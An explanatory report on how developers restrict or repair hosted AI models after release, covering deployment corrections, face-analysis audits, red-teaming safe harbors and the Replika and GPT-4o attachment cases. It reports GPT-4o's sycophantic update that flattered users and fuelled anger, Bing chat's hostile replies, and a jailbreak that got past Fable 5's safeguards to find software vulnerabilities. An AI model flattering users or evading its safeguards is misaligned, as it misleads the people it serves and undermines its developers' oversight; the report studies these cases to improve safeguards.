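# Getting AI developers to add safeguards to systems already in use

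## What can be changed after release, and who can ask for it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text. The developer, the company that builds such a system and controls its design, tests it before release and adds safeguards, which are measures that limit what the system does, who may use it or what happens when someone misuses it. Testing never covers everything, and after release people use the system in ways the development team never tried. Some of them find faults, suffer harm or object to the rules, and then ask the developer to change something that many other people already rely on.

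Almost every way of correcting a model after release works only on hosted models. A hosted model runs on servers that belong to the developer or a partner, and users send it messages over the internet without ever holding a copy. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that training produces.

### The layers of a hosted model

The developer of a hosted chatbot can intervene at any step in handling a user's message. The service checks the account and its remaining allowance, then combines the message with the earlier conversation and a set of standing instructions. A screening program may check this text before the model writes a reply, and a second may check the reply before the user sees it.

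The system prompt, the model's standing instructions, is the quickest part to change because it is ordinary text, and a new version can reach every user within hours. OpenAI changed it in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", as OpenAI put it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update went out on Friday 25 April. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday and began returning users to the previous version on Monday. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows such changes, called the edit a temporary fix. Editing a system prompt doesn't change the model's training, so clever users can often get around the new instructions. The edit can also spoil the tone of answers that had nothing wrong with them.

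Further training changes a model more deeply because the developer adjusts its parameters. It takes at least days, and often weeks, and it can go wrong, as it did with the GPT-4o update, which was meant to improve the model but altered its manner everywhere. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, warn that a developer must test both whether a repair holds and whether it has caused new faults. They add that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards the replies people prefer, makes a model less likely to produce dangerous outputs but does not remove its ability to do so. Going back to an older version is much faster, if the developer has kept one and can accept its defects.

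A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that sorts inputs, outputs or accounts, and it can block requests without changes to the main model. Developers can adjust its sensitivity quickly, but training a new one takes longer. In June 2026 Anthropic built one for Claude Fable 5 in less than three weeks, after researchers at Amazon found a technique that got past the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks this one technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, but also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

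Developers can later reduce how often safeguards interfere with use. Anthropic retuned the biology safeguards on 7 August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology questions in the company's tests. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, claims 60% fewer false positives. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that allowed users to look for vulnerabilities.

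Account rules determine who can use a system. A developer can block one user in minutes and a whole country in little more time, as OpenAI once did with Italy. Such rules are harder to apply when the developer doesn't know who the user is. O'Brien and colleagues observe that paying customers are easy to identify, but people who reach the model through another company's app are not. Age rules take longer to build. Some rely on age prediction, which uses behaviour to estimate whether a user is a minor. Its mistakes put some adults under children's restrictions and treat some children as adults.

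Usage limits, such as a cap on messages per day, can take effect the same day, but they restrict everyone, including people who were doing no harm. Removing a feature is about as fast and tends to break products that businesses built on it. For example, if a developer shortens the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), any product whose prompts exceed the new length stops working.

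The last option is to withdraw the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic replies, and Meta pulled Galactica, which invented facts, after three days. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) had a script querying the model once a minute, and his access ended at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes later. This is only one user's log, but it gives a fair idea of the speed. Fable 5 had been available for three days, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. Withdrawing an older model would do more damage because more businesses depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues think a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries.

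### The Bing chat limits of February 2023

Microsoft opened a chat mode in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, with no cap on conversation length. Within days, users and journalists were publishing hostile replies. Prakash (2023), a reporter at Fortune, wrote that the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" after learning that a user was a journalist. On the night of 15 February, Microsoft acknowledged the problem in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, and wrote that it occurred in sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model. The next morning, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a conversation that, according to GeekWire, had unsettled him so much that he could not sleep.

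On Friday 17 February, in a second post under the heading *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the service cleared the earlier conversation so it could no longer influence replies. The cap could follow the company's admission by only two days because it needed no retraining.

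The five-turn cap removed the condition that Microsoft blamed, since a chat could no longer reach a fifteenth question. It is harder to tell whether the cap stopped hostile replies in short chats. Microsoft's notice gave figures on usage (about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages) but none on bad replies.

The following week, Microsoft acknowledged that many users wanted the long chats back. It raised the cap to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quoted its plan to raise the daily cap to 100. It did so on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*. The cap limited sessions while Microsoft worked on slower repairs, including a revised prompt, version 96. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who announced these changes,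 described that prompt as a prerequisite for longer sessions. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported that by 1 June the cap was 30 turns per session and 300 per day. The new session limit was twice the length at which Microsoft had first found problems.

### Why open weights are different

A developer has no such options with a copy that someone else holds. Whoever downloads a model writes its system prompt, decides whether to run a classifier beside it, and needs no account to use it. The developer can publish a corrected version and change any hosted service it runs on the same model, but nobody has to install the correction, and the old files keep circulating. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their proposal for this reason, calling the restrictions they discuss "largely unenforceable" for such models. If someone stole a hosted model's weights,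 the developer would have no such options with that copy either.

Cloud companies could still partly limit harm from an open-weight model after its release, because most large-scale use of AI runs on their computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggested in an appendix to a 2023 paper that these companies could trace a harmful deployment to a customer and shut it down. This would do little about a model small enough to run on a private machine. Anyone who wants safeguards on an open-weight model has far more to gain by asking before release than after it.

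### Deployment corrections: a proposal and its uptake

O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, brought the scattered tools for restricting hosted models after release into one scheme. They call these restrictions "deployment corrections" and distinguish five kinds. They were worried about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. The table gives an example of each kind. Mythos 5, in the first row, is a version of Fable 5 that has fewer safeguards and that Anthropic reserved for selected partners.

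| Kind of correction | What the developer does | Case |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Bars certain users or groups, or admits only an approved list | Mythos 5 returned in June 2026 for a set of US organisations only |
| Access frequency limits | Caps prompts, outputs, users or applications | Bing's 50 turns per day |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filters outputs, resets sessions, shortens the context window, limits autonomy | Bing's fresh start after five turns; Fable 5's classifiers |
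| Use case restrictions | Prohibits some applications, narrows the model to one task or limits its use of other software | Fable 5.1 users may look for vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits for them |
| Shutdown | Takes the model off the market, cuts its power or destroys it | Tay, Galactica, and Fable 5 for 19 days |

Most of the paper concerns organisation, which it divides into four stages modelled on incident response in cybersecurity. In the preparation stage, the developer decides what evidence will trigger a correction, who may order it and what customers will fall back on. It also writes the right to restrict the model into its contracts. In one example, the trigger is proof that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company then calls an emergency meeting, keeps access open for safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to an older model.

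The company monitors a released model by testing it repeatedly, scanning prompts and replies automatically, and collecting reports from users, researchers and the press. Staff then separate real incidents from false alarms. They first contain the incident, sometimes just by disabling an account, and then repair the underlying fault, while the company alerts the authorities and its customers. Afterward, the company tests the repaired model before restoring it and works out why earlier checks missed the problem.

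The paper illustrates this scheme with invented scenarios and predicts that developers will hesitate, since a company can lose money, customers and reputation by making a correction. Parts of the scheme have since appeared in practice, though they may not have come from the paper. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI published a review of what it had missed and promised to announce even subtle updates. Anthropic went further with Fable 5 in June 2026. It shut the model down, repaired it, and restored access after a US government centre had tested the new safeguards, with an older model as the fallback for blocked requests. Anthropic also announced plans for a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards) and a programme through which outside researchers could submit them. This account of the Fable 5 case comes entirely from Anthropic.

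The government's order barred foreign nationals from the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut them down for all users. Anthropic also wrote that developers still had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, almost three years after O'Brien and colleagues asked for a standard approach across companies. It was only beginning to draft a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores four things: how much capability the technique adds, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it.

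### Persuasion, pressure and compulsion

Only the developer, or a partner that hosts the model, can operate these controls. Everyone else has to get the developer to use them, and the ways of doing so differ in the consequences of a refusal.

Persuasion means giving the developer reasons, such as a test result, a report of a flaw or an argument about harm. Anyone can try it, including users, academics, employees, rival companies and ministers. It can be enough if the developer did not know about the problem or already wanted to fix it, but the developer is free to ignore it. According to Willison's excerpt from OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update, some of the company's expert testers had indicated before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

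Pressure works by making a company worse off if it refuses a request. Customers can cancel, journalists and researchers can damage the company's reputation, and employees can resign or speak out. Investors and cloud companies can threaten to withdraw money or computers. Injured people can threaten to sue, and officials can hint at new laws without issuing any order. People can also press a company to loosen a restriction. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company retreated from those limits one day after the model's release, after AI researchers and developers had accused it of "secret sabotage". The Bing users who wanted their long chats back were also pressing for a restriction to be loosened.

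Compulsion means issuing a binding order. Courts can do this, and so can governments and regulators where the law gives them the power. Powers to order a recall vary widely between countries. A company's senior management can also order its own staff to make a change. A customer can't issue a binding order itself, but with a suitable contract it can ask a court to enforce the terms.

The directive on Fable 5 was compulsion in this sense. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, attributes it to the US Department of Commerce. Anthropic complied the same evening, though it disputed the grounds, arguing that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known and that other public models could find them too. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the company had to work out for itself which fault to fix.

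In practice, one form often leads to another. The Amazon researchers had produced evidence of the kind used to persuade, and the government based an order on it within three days of the model's release. Even a polite letter from a regulator that can order a recall puts pressure on the recipient.

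## Audits of face-analysis software and reports of flaws in language models

An outsider with no power over a developer can still test its product and publish the results. An audit is a systematic test of this kind against a stated standard. It is most useful if the tester can repeat it after the company claims to have fixed a fault. Researchers repeated one audit that began in 2017 with software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph.

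### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++. All three were hosted services that labeled pictures sent by customers as "male" or "female". Joy Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, which belonged to one of the companies being audited.

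Buolamwini and Gebru needed new photographs because the existing test sets contained so few women with dark skin. In a benchmark that the US government released in 2015, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. Software could score well on that benchmark and still fail badly on darker-skinned women. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist rated the faces on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types. The researchers called types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

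Microsoft's classifier was wrong on 6.3% of all the portraits, Megvii's on 10.0% and IBM's on 12.1%. Most of the errors were on portraits of darker-skinned women, for whom the error rates were 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Megvii and 34.7% at IBM. No company's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%. Random guessing would have been wrong about half the time.

Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked only at South Africa, where the portraits were good and skin types varied. They checked this because the European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits than the African ones, which might have explained part of the gap. Every mistake that Microsoft's classifier made on the South African portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. The portraits had cooperative subjects and steady light, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday pictures.

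The researchers published the results in steps borrowed from coordinated disclosure, the computer security practice of reporting a flaw privately to the developer and publishing it after an agreed time. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with all company names removed. The New York Times named the companies on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented the paper at a conference two weeks later. The companies had seven weeks to prepare a response but could not prevent publication by staying silent. Because the audit named three competitors together, any company that fixed its product also made the other two look worse.

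### The second test

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same portraits, which the companies still had not received. They added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos, a small firm, because it had responded publicly to the first audit. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, May 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
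|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 0.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 0.0 |

IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. IBM's faster repair left the largest gap of the three. The error rate over all portraits fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so none of the companies had to give up overall accuracy.

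In its replication of the audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only answers in which the software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer. Both figures can be correct, but a customer whose product acts on every answer will get the higher error rate. A second test by outsiders is useful because a company that announces a repair also chooses how to measure it.

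### How much of the change the audit caused

The audit very likely had some influence. All three companies released new versions within about six months of the private notice, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced theirs. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still had large gaps in August 2018, so ordinary product development had not closed them.

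The size of the influence is much harder to judge. IBM and Microsoft both said they had already been working on the problem, according to The New York Times' *Facial recognition is accurate but only if you are a white man* (2018). The claim served their interests, but IBM's speed gives it some support. In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*, IBM architect Ruchir Puri stressed the influence of training data and mentioned half a million images in connection with the new model. A company starting from nothing would have had to work quickly to gather that many images and train a model on them in 66 days.

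The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks in the table, because nobody tested them in 2017. Amazon may have improved as fast as the others from a worse start, or it may not have improved at all. Estimating the effect of being named would require comparing how much the named and unnamed companies changed over the same period. The audit also influenced Kairos, which the researchers picked because it had reacted.

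Even with 2017 figures for every company, the design could not separate the effect of the private notice from the effects of the press coverage or the rivalry between the companies, because all three companies experienced them together. The size of the improvement among darker-skinned women also does not prove that the companies aimed at that group. The classifiers already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men, so the gains from any general upgrade had to appear in other groups. The published paper described the test set well enough for others to rebuild it, so the companies may also have tuned their software to similar pictures.

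### Amazon's objections and its pause on police use

Amazon rejected the results when they appeared in January 2019. It argued that Raji and Buolamwini had tested facial analysis, which assigns traits such as sex or age to a face, while police used facial recognition, which compares faces to find a match. It also said that they had tested an outdated version of its software and that it advised police to accept only matches with a confidence of 99% or more.

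The distinction between the two tasks is sound, since a classifier that mistakes a woman for a man has not matched her to a suspect. But the underlying worry applied to recognition too. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and measured how often they wrongly matched the faces of two different people. The rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. That range is too wide to show how well any one company's product worked.

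In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would not let police use its face recognition software for a year. It later extended the pause indefinitely. IBM left the face recognition market that month, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law. The timing suggests that the protests triggered these decisions. Critics had already used the audit in their arguments, and a group of Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling to police.

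The pause met a different demand from the one Buolamwini and Gebru had raised in 2018. They had asked for equal accuracy, which a new model can provide. Many opponents of police use object to surveillance itself, which a more accurate product makes more effective, so Amazon could not have satisfied them by improving the software.

### Repairs on the tasks that auditors had tested

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Amazon's software again in October 2019, along with Microsoft's and that of Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered. They used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, and tested tasks such as estimating age and detecting smiles as well as guessing sex.

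In classifying people by sex, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon. Amazon had publicly disputed the earlier findings, and it had released a new version of its software between the two tests. The tests used different photographs, so Amazon's fall from 31 points to half a point is not an exact measure of its progress. Clarifai had a gap of 19.1 points on the same celebrity photographs, so they were not simply too easy.

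The gap on age, which no earlier audit had examined, was about 29 points at both Microsoft and Amazon. Darker-skinned women again got the worst results. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may repair only what a public audit has measured. Age may also be harder to judge. Even with a margin of eight years, Microsoft's software was right only 74% of the time and Amazon's 58%. But Clarifai's results suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Its gap was smaller on age (11.2 points) than on sex, although its age estimates were poor for everyone. With three companies and 80 faces, the pattern is suggestive at best.

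If the pattern is real, whoever designs an audit largely decides what will be repaired, and may choose badly. Raji and colleagues point out that software that sorts everyone into male and female can harm transgender and non-binary people even when its error rates are equal. Repairs can also cause harm. IBM responded to the gaps in its data by collecting a large set of faces from the photo site Flickr, though neither the photographers nor the people pictured had agreed to this use.

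### Forty campaigns to end the use of an algorithm

Many campaigns aim to end a system's use, however accurate it is. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 such campaigns, against systems ranging from chatbots to software for policing, hiring and welfare. In 24 cases, the system's owner had stopped developing or using it because of its actual or potential harms. The owner is whoever controls the system, which may be the developer or a deployer, such as a city or hospital that uses the system to serve others.

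The researchers derived six phases from a timeline of each case: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. A campaign may skip phases or return to earlier ones. Discovery can come late, as in Pittsburgh, where the city tried out crime-prediction software for more than a year before the public learned of it. In the diagnosis phase, critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers had home care nurses fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, then used them to estimate how a planned algorithm would affect people's care. In the dissemination phase, critics bring their criticism to a wider public. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment, and decided to stop it two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it.

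Dialogue begins when the system's owner responds, often with a denial. When an Instagram user described harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an executive of the association accused her of lying. The executive deleted the comment after other users protested, and the association later withdrew the chatbot. After the dialogue, an owner may repair the system, leave it alone or abandon it, and some owners try a repair first.

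"Death" covers the aftermath of abandonment, which often disappoints the people a system has harmed. Most owners did not revisit decisions the algorithm had already made. British exam boards were an exception and replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments. The product may also remain in use elsewhere. The company behind PredPol, a crime prediction program, changed its name a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, and it still had contracts with dozens of other cities.

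In most cases, the owner chose to abandon the system. Courts and government agencies could force owners to stop, but those cases took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement. New laws banning a particular use took less time than lawsuits under older laws.

Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that help or hinder a campaign. Consumer products were dropped faster than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to drop than software on which other processes depended. Arkansas, for example, had to find a new way to allocate home care after its courts ruled against an algorithm. Early public notice, access for independent testers and visible criticism, especially in the press,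 all helped. What the owner hoped to gain from the system also mattered. The last factor is the law, which often does not hold the vendor responsible. In Arkansas, the state, not the organisation that had developed the algorithm, paid the whole settlement.

A hosted consumer chatbot has several of the helpful features on this list. Its users know it exists, anyone can test it, and little depends on it at first. That last advantage shrinks as businesses build products on the model.

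Owners who settled complaints in private were less likely to repair or abandon the system. In one case, Zoom's virtual backgrounds tended to work less well for people with darker skin. The company responded only after one user's post about the problem had spread widely, and then invited him to a call. He came away believing Zoom was serious about the problem, but the public never learned what the company had promised him.

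The way the researchers chose their cases could bias this finding more than any other. They searched incident databases, research articles and the web, asked experts, and selected cases with enough public material to reconstruct the events. When a company quietly fixes a fault after a private complaint, there is no such material. Private complaints may therefore succeed far more often than these 40 cases suggest, and the study cannot show whether they do.

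The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, because campaigns that nobody reported could not enter the sample, and the researchers stopped adding cases once new ones yielded no new themes. They also counted a system as abandoned if at least one of its users gave it up, as happened with PredPol. Lawsuits may look slow partly because they deal with the most stubborn owners, since cases reach a court mostly because the owner has already refused. The study relies on public sources, so it records only the reasons that owners chose to give.

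The study's proportions also do not apply to campaigns for safeguards, because Johnson and colleagues treat repair and abandonment as different outcomes. A campaign that won a good repair and nothing more would count among the 16 that did not end in abandonment, but someone who wants a chatbot to refuse certain requests would call it a success. The phases and hindering factors probably do apply.

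### Reporting flaws in language models

Researchers who test language models need more protection than the face auditors did. An outsider who tests a commercial service may break its terms of use, or even the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers. Buolamwini and Gebru kept this risk small by sending in ordinary portraits, as any customer might. A researcher testing a chatbot's safeguards has to request what the rules forbid. This looks like misuse in the company's records, and the company may close the account.

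*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by MIT researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a remedy. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Under the proposal, a developer makes a legal promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for doing so. A developer that alone decides who counts as a good-faith researcher can favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it, so the paper suggested letting independent bodies such as universities decide, or at least giving researchers a fair way to appeal. The same worry applies to evaluators whom a company admits to its own offices, because they also depend on its permission.

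Longpre and a larger group followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), about what happens after someone finds a flaw. They asked for a standard report form, for developers to accept reports of many kinds of flaws, and for a shared centre that would pass each report to everyone affected. The centre matters because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. A researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed, and publishing the trick to warn them all also helps people who would misuse it.

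Developers have adopted parts of the 2025 proposal. By 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic were offering money for certain jailbreaks of their biology safeguards, though only to testers they had accepted in advance. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic also planned a reporting programme and a shared severity scale. These measures all concern jailbreaks, so they would not help a researcher who found that a chatbot gave worse medical advice to women, although the proposal covers such flaws too.

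The form of a report also matters, as the vague government order on Fable 5 showed. With a standard report, Anthropic would have known which safeguard had failed and how to reproduce the problem.

No one knows how often developers fix the flaws that researchers report. Companies announce repairs but have little reason to list the reports they turned down, so the published cases don't show what share of reports lead to repairs. A shared centre could count both repairs and rejected reports. It would also need to check the repairs, which is harder for language models than for face-analysis software. Raji and Buolamwini could submit the same 1,270 portraits and count the errors again, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and a safeguard that stops the reported wording may miss a paraphrase. A retest would have to include many variants of the original request, some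 of them withheld from the developer so that it couldn't train the model on them.

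## Replika, GPT-4o and users attached to the old version

Restricting a chatbot can take away behaviour that some users value, whereas IBM's and Microsoft's customers lost nothing when the companies made their face classifiers more accurate. Users may want the old behaviour back even if it puts them or others at risk. Users of Replika in 2023 and of GPT-4o in 2025 described the change to their chatbot as if someone close to them had died, and both developers restored the old version for some of them.

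### The Italian order and the end of erotic role-play

Replika is a companion chatbot, designed to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with each user. Luka, a San Francisco company, launched it in 2017. Users could make it a friend, a mentor or a partner, and roughly half had a romantic relationship with it, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Subscribers paid $19.99 a month, or $299.99 for life, for features that included erotic role-play.

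On 2 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority (the Garante) ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy immediately. Allen & Overy's *Garante restricts personal data processing by an AI chatbot* traces the order to press reports that Replika put minors and emotionally vulnerable people at risk. Luka had 20 days to comply, or it could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

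Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning them. A Replika that used to answer sexual messages with sexual messages now replied "let's change the subject". On Reddit, users wrote of heartbreak and sudden rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let everyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version, including erotic role-play. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". People who joined later did not get this option.

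The Garante later fined Luka €5 million. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published the grounds in *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*. As of the day of the order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no age checks, although it said that minors could not use the app. The change that users mourned had mainly affected paying subscribers. The measure most directly concerned with children was the age checks Luka introduced after the order, and the Garante found that these were still deficient.

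### How Replika's users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues, most of them marketing researchers, first asked 101 people from Reddit's Replika forums to rate the chatbot and seven other relationships for support, satisfaction and closeness. Replika scored higher than a close friend and lower than a close family member. In a second survey, 120 users rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn various losses. The average was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The gap between Replika and the brand was a medium-sized effect (d = 0.57, or 0.57 standard deviations). Both groups came from fan communities, so they were probably more devoted than the average user.

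To study the update itself, the researchers collected 12,793 Reddit posts written by 3,784 users in January and February 2023 and used software to sort them by sentiment. Daily posts rose from about 23 negative and 24 positive before 3 February to 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards. Because people were posting four times as much overall, the share of negative posts is a better measure than the count. That share rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 (d = 1.84 for the difference between the two years).

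Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. They found that 65 clearly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in Replika and 40 described the companion as lost altogether.

These figures are good evidence that the update upset many active users. They don't measure how many people became ill, because upset users post more often and a keyword in a post is not a diagnosis. The comparison with 2022 makes a seasonal effect unlikely, but news of the Italian order broke at the same time, and some of the fear and anger may have been about that.

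### The GPT-4o update that test users liked

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 as a general assistant, but many people came to use it for company and comfort. It remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In its review of the sycophantic April 2025 update, OpenAI admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" had not been a primary focus.

According to the same review, the April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used to train the model, and people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

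The update generally did well in automated tests before its release. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version, and the test users seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect it, because a sycophantic model tries too hard to please them.

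OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user ratings were good. It took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. The faulty update had been in full use for only three days, so users had little time to grow attached to it.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o without notice. The company presented GPT-5 mainly as a better product, but also claimed it was safer. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies.

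Thousands of users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", a remark quoted in Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that this happened within 24 hours, while Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) reports that it took five days. The first may be counting to OpenAI's promise to restore the model and the second to its actual return.

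An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests why an upgrade can provoke grief. They asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who read that their companion now understood language much better rated their mourning at 21 out of 100, against 14 for those whose companion had not changed. Those who read that the new abilities meant their companion was also in love with hundreds of other users rated it at 40. The first effect was small (d = 0.36) and the second large (d = 1.01), so most of the distress came from damage to the relationship.

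### Sensitive messages and OpenAI's estimates

After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI tried a narrower safeguard. On 2 September 2025, it announced that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering (OpenAI, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). By late September, people who had chosen GPT-4o were complaining that other models were answering them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing such a system. It could switch models for a single message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

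This safeguard left GPT-4o in place for most conversations but replaced it when a conversation became emotional, which is when an attached user would have noticed and minded most.

On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of crisis or attachment. It also reported how clinicians rated an updated GPT-5 against GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

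| Sign in the conversation | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Reduction in undesired answers, GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

The percentages are tiny, but Clubic puts ChatGPT's users at 800 million. On that figure, 0.15% is 1.2 million people, and 0.07% is 560,000.

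To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and used a system to flag conversations that matched. Such conversations are so rare that a small change in method can change the figures a lot. To catch a useful share of the worrying conversations, the system also has to flag some harmless ones. One person can count in more than one row. For suicide, the figure for messages includes implicit signs, while the figure for users covers only explicit ones. The estimates cover everyone on ChatGPT, so they don't show whether people who chose GPT-4o were more attached or more troubled than the rest.

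The clinicians rated about 1,800 answers and agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. The improvement over GPT-4o is large enough to take seriously, but the ratings measured the quality of the answers, not what happened to the people who received them. Part of the improvement came after August, so the users who lost GPT-4o that month did not yet have the better safeguards. In an automated test on hard mental health conversations, the earlier GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of cases and the October version in 92%.

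### The retirement of GPT-4o

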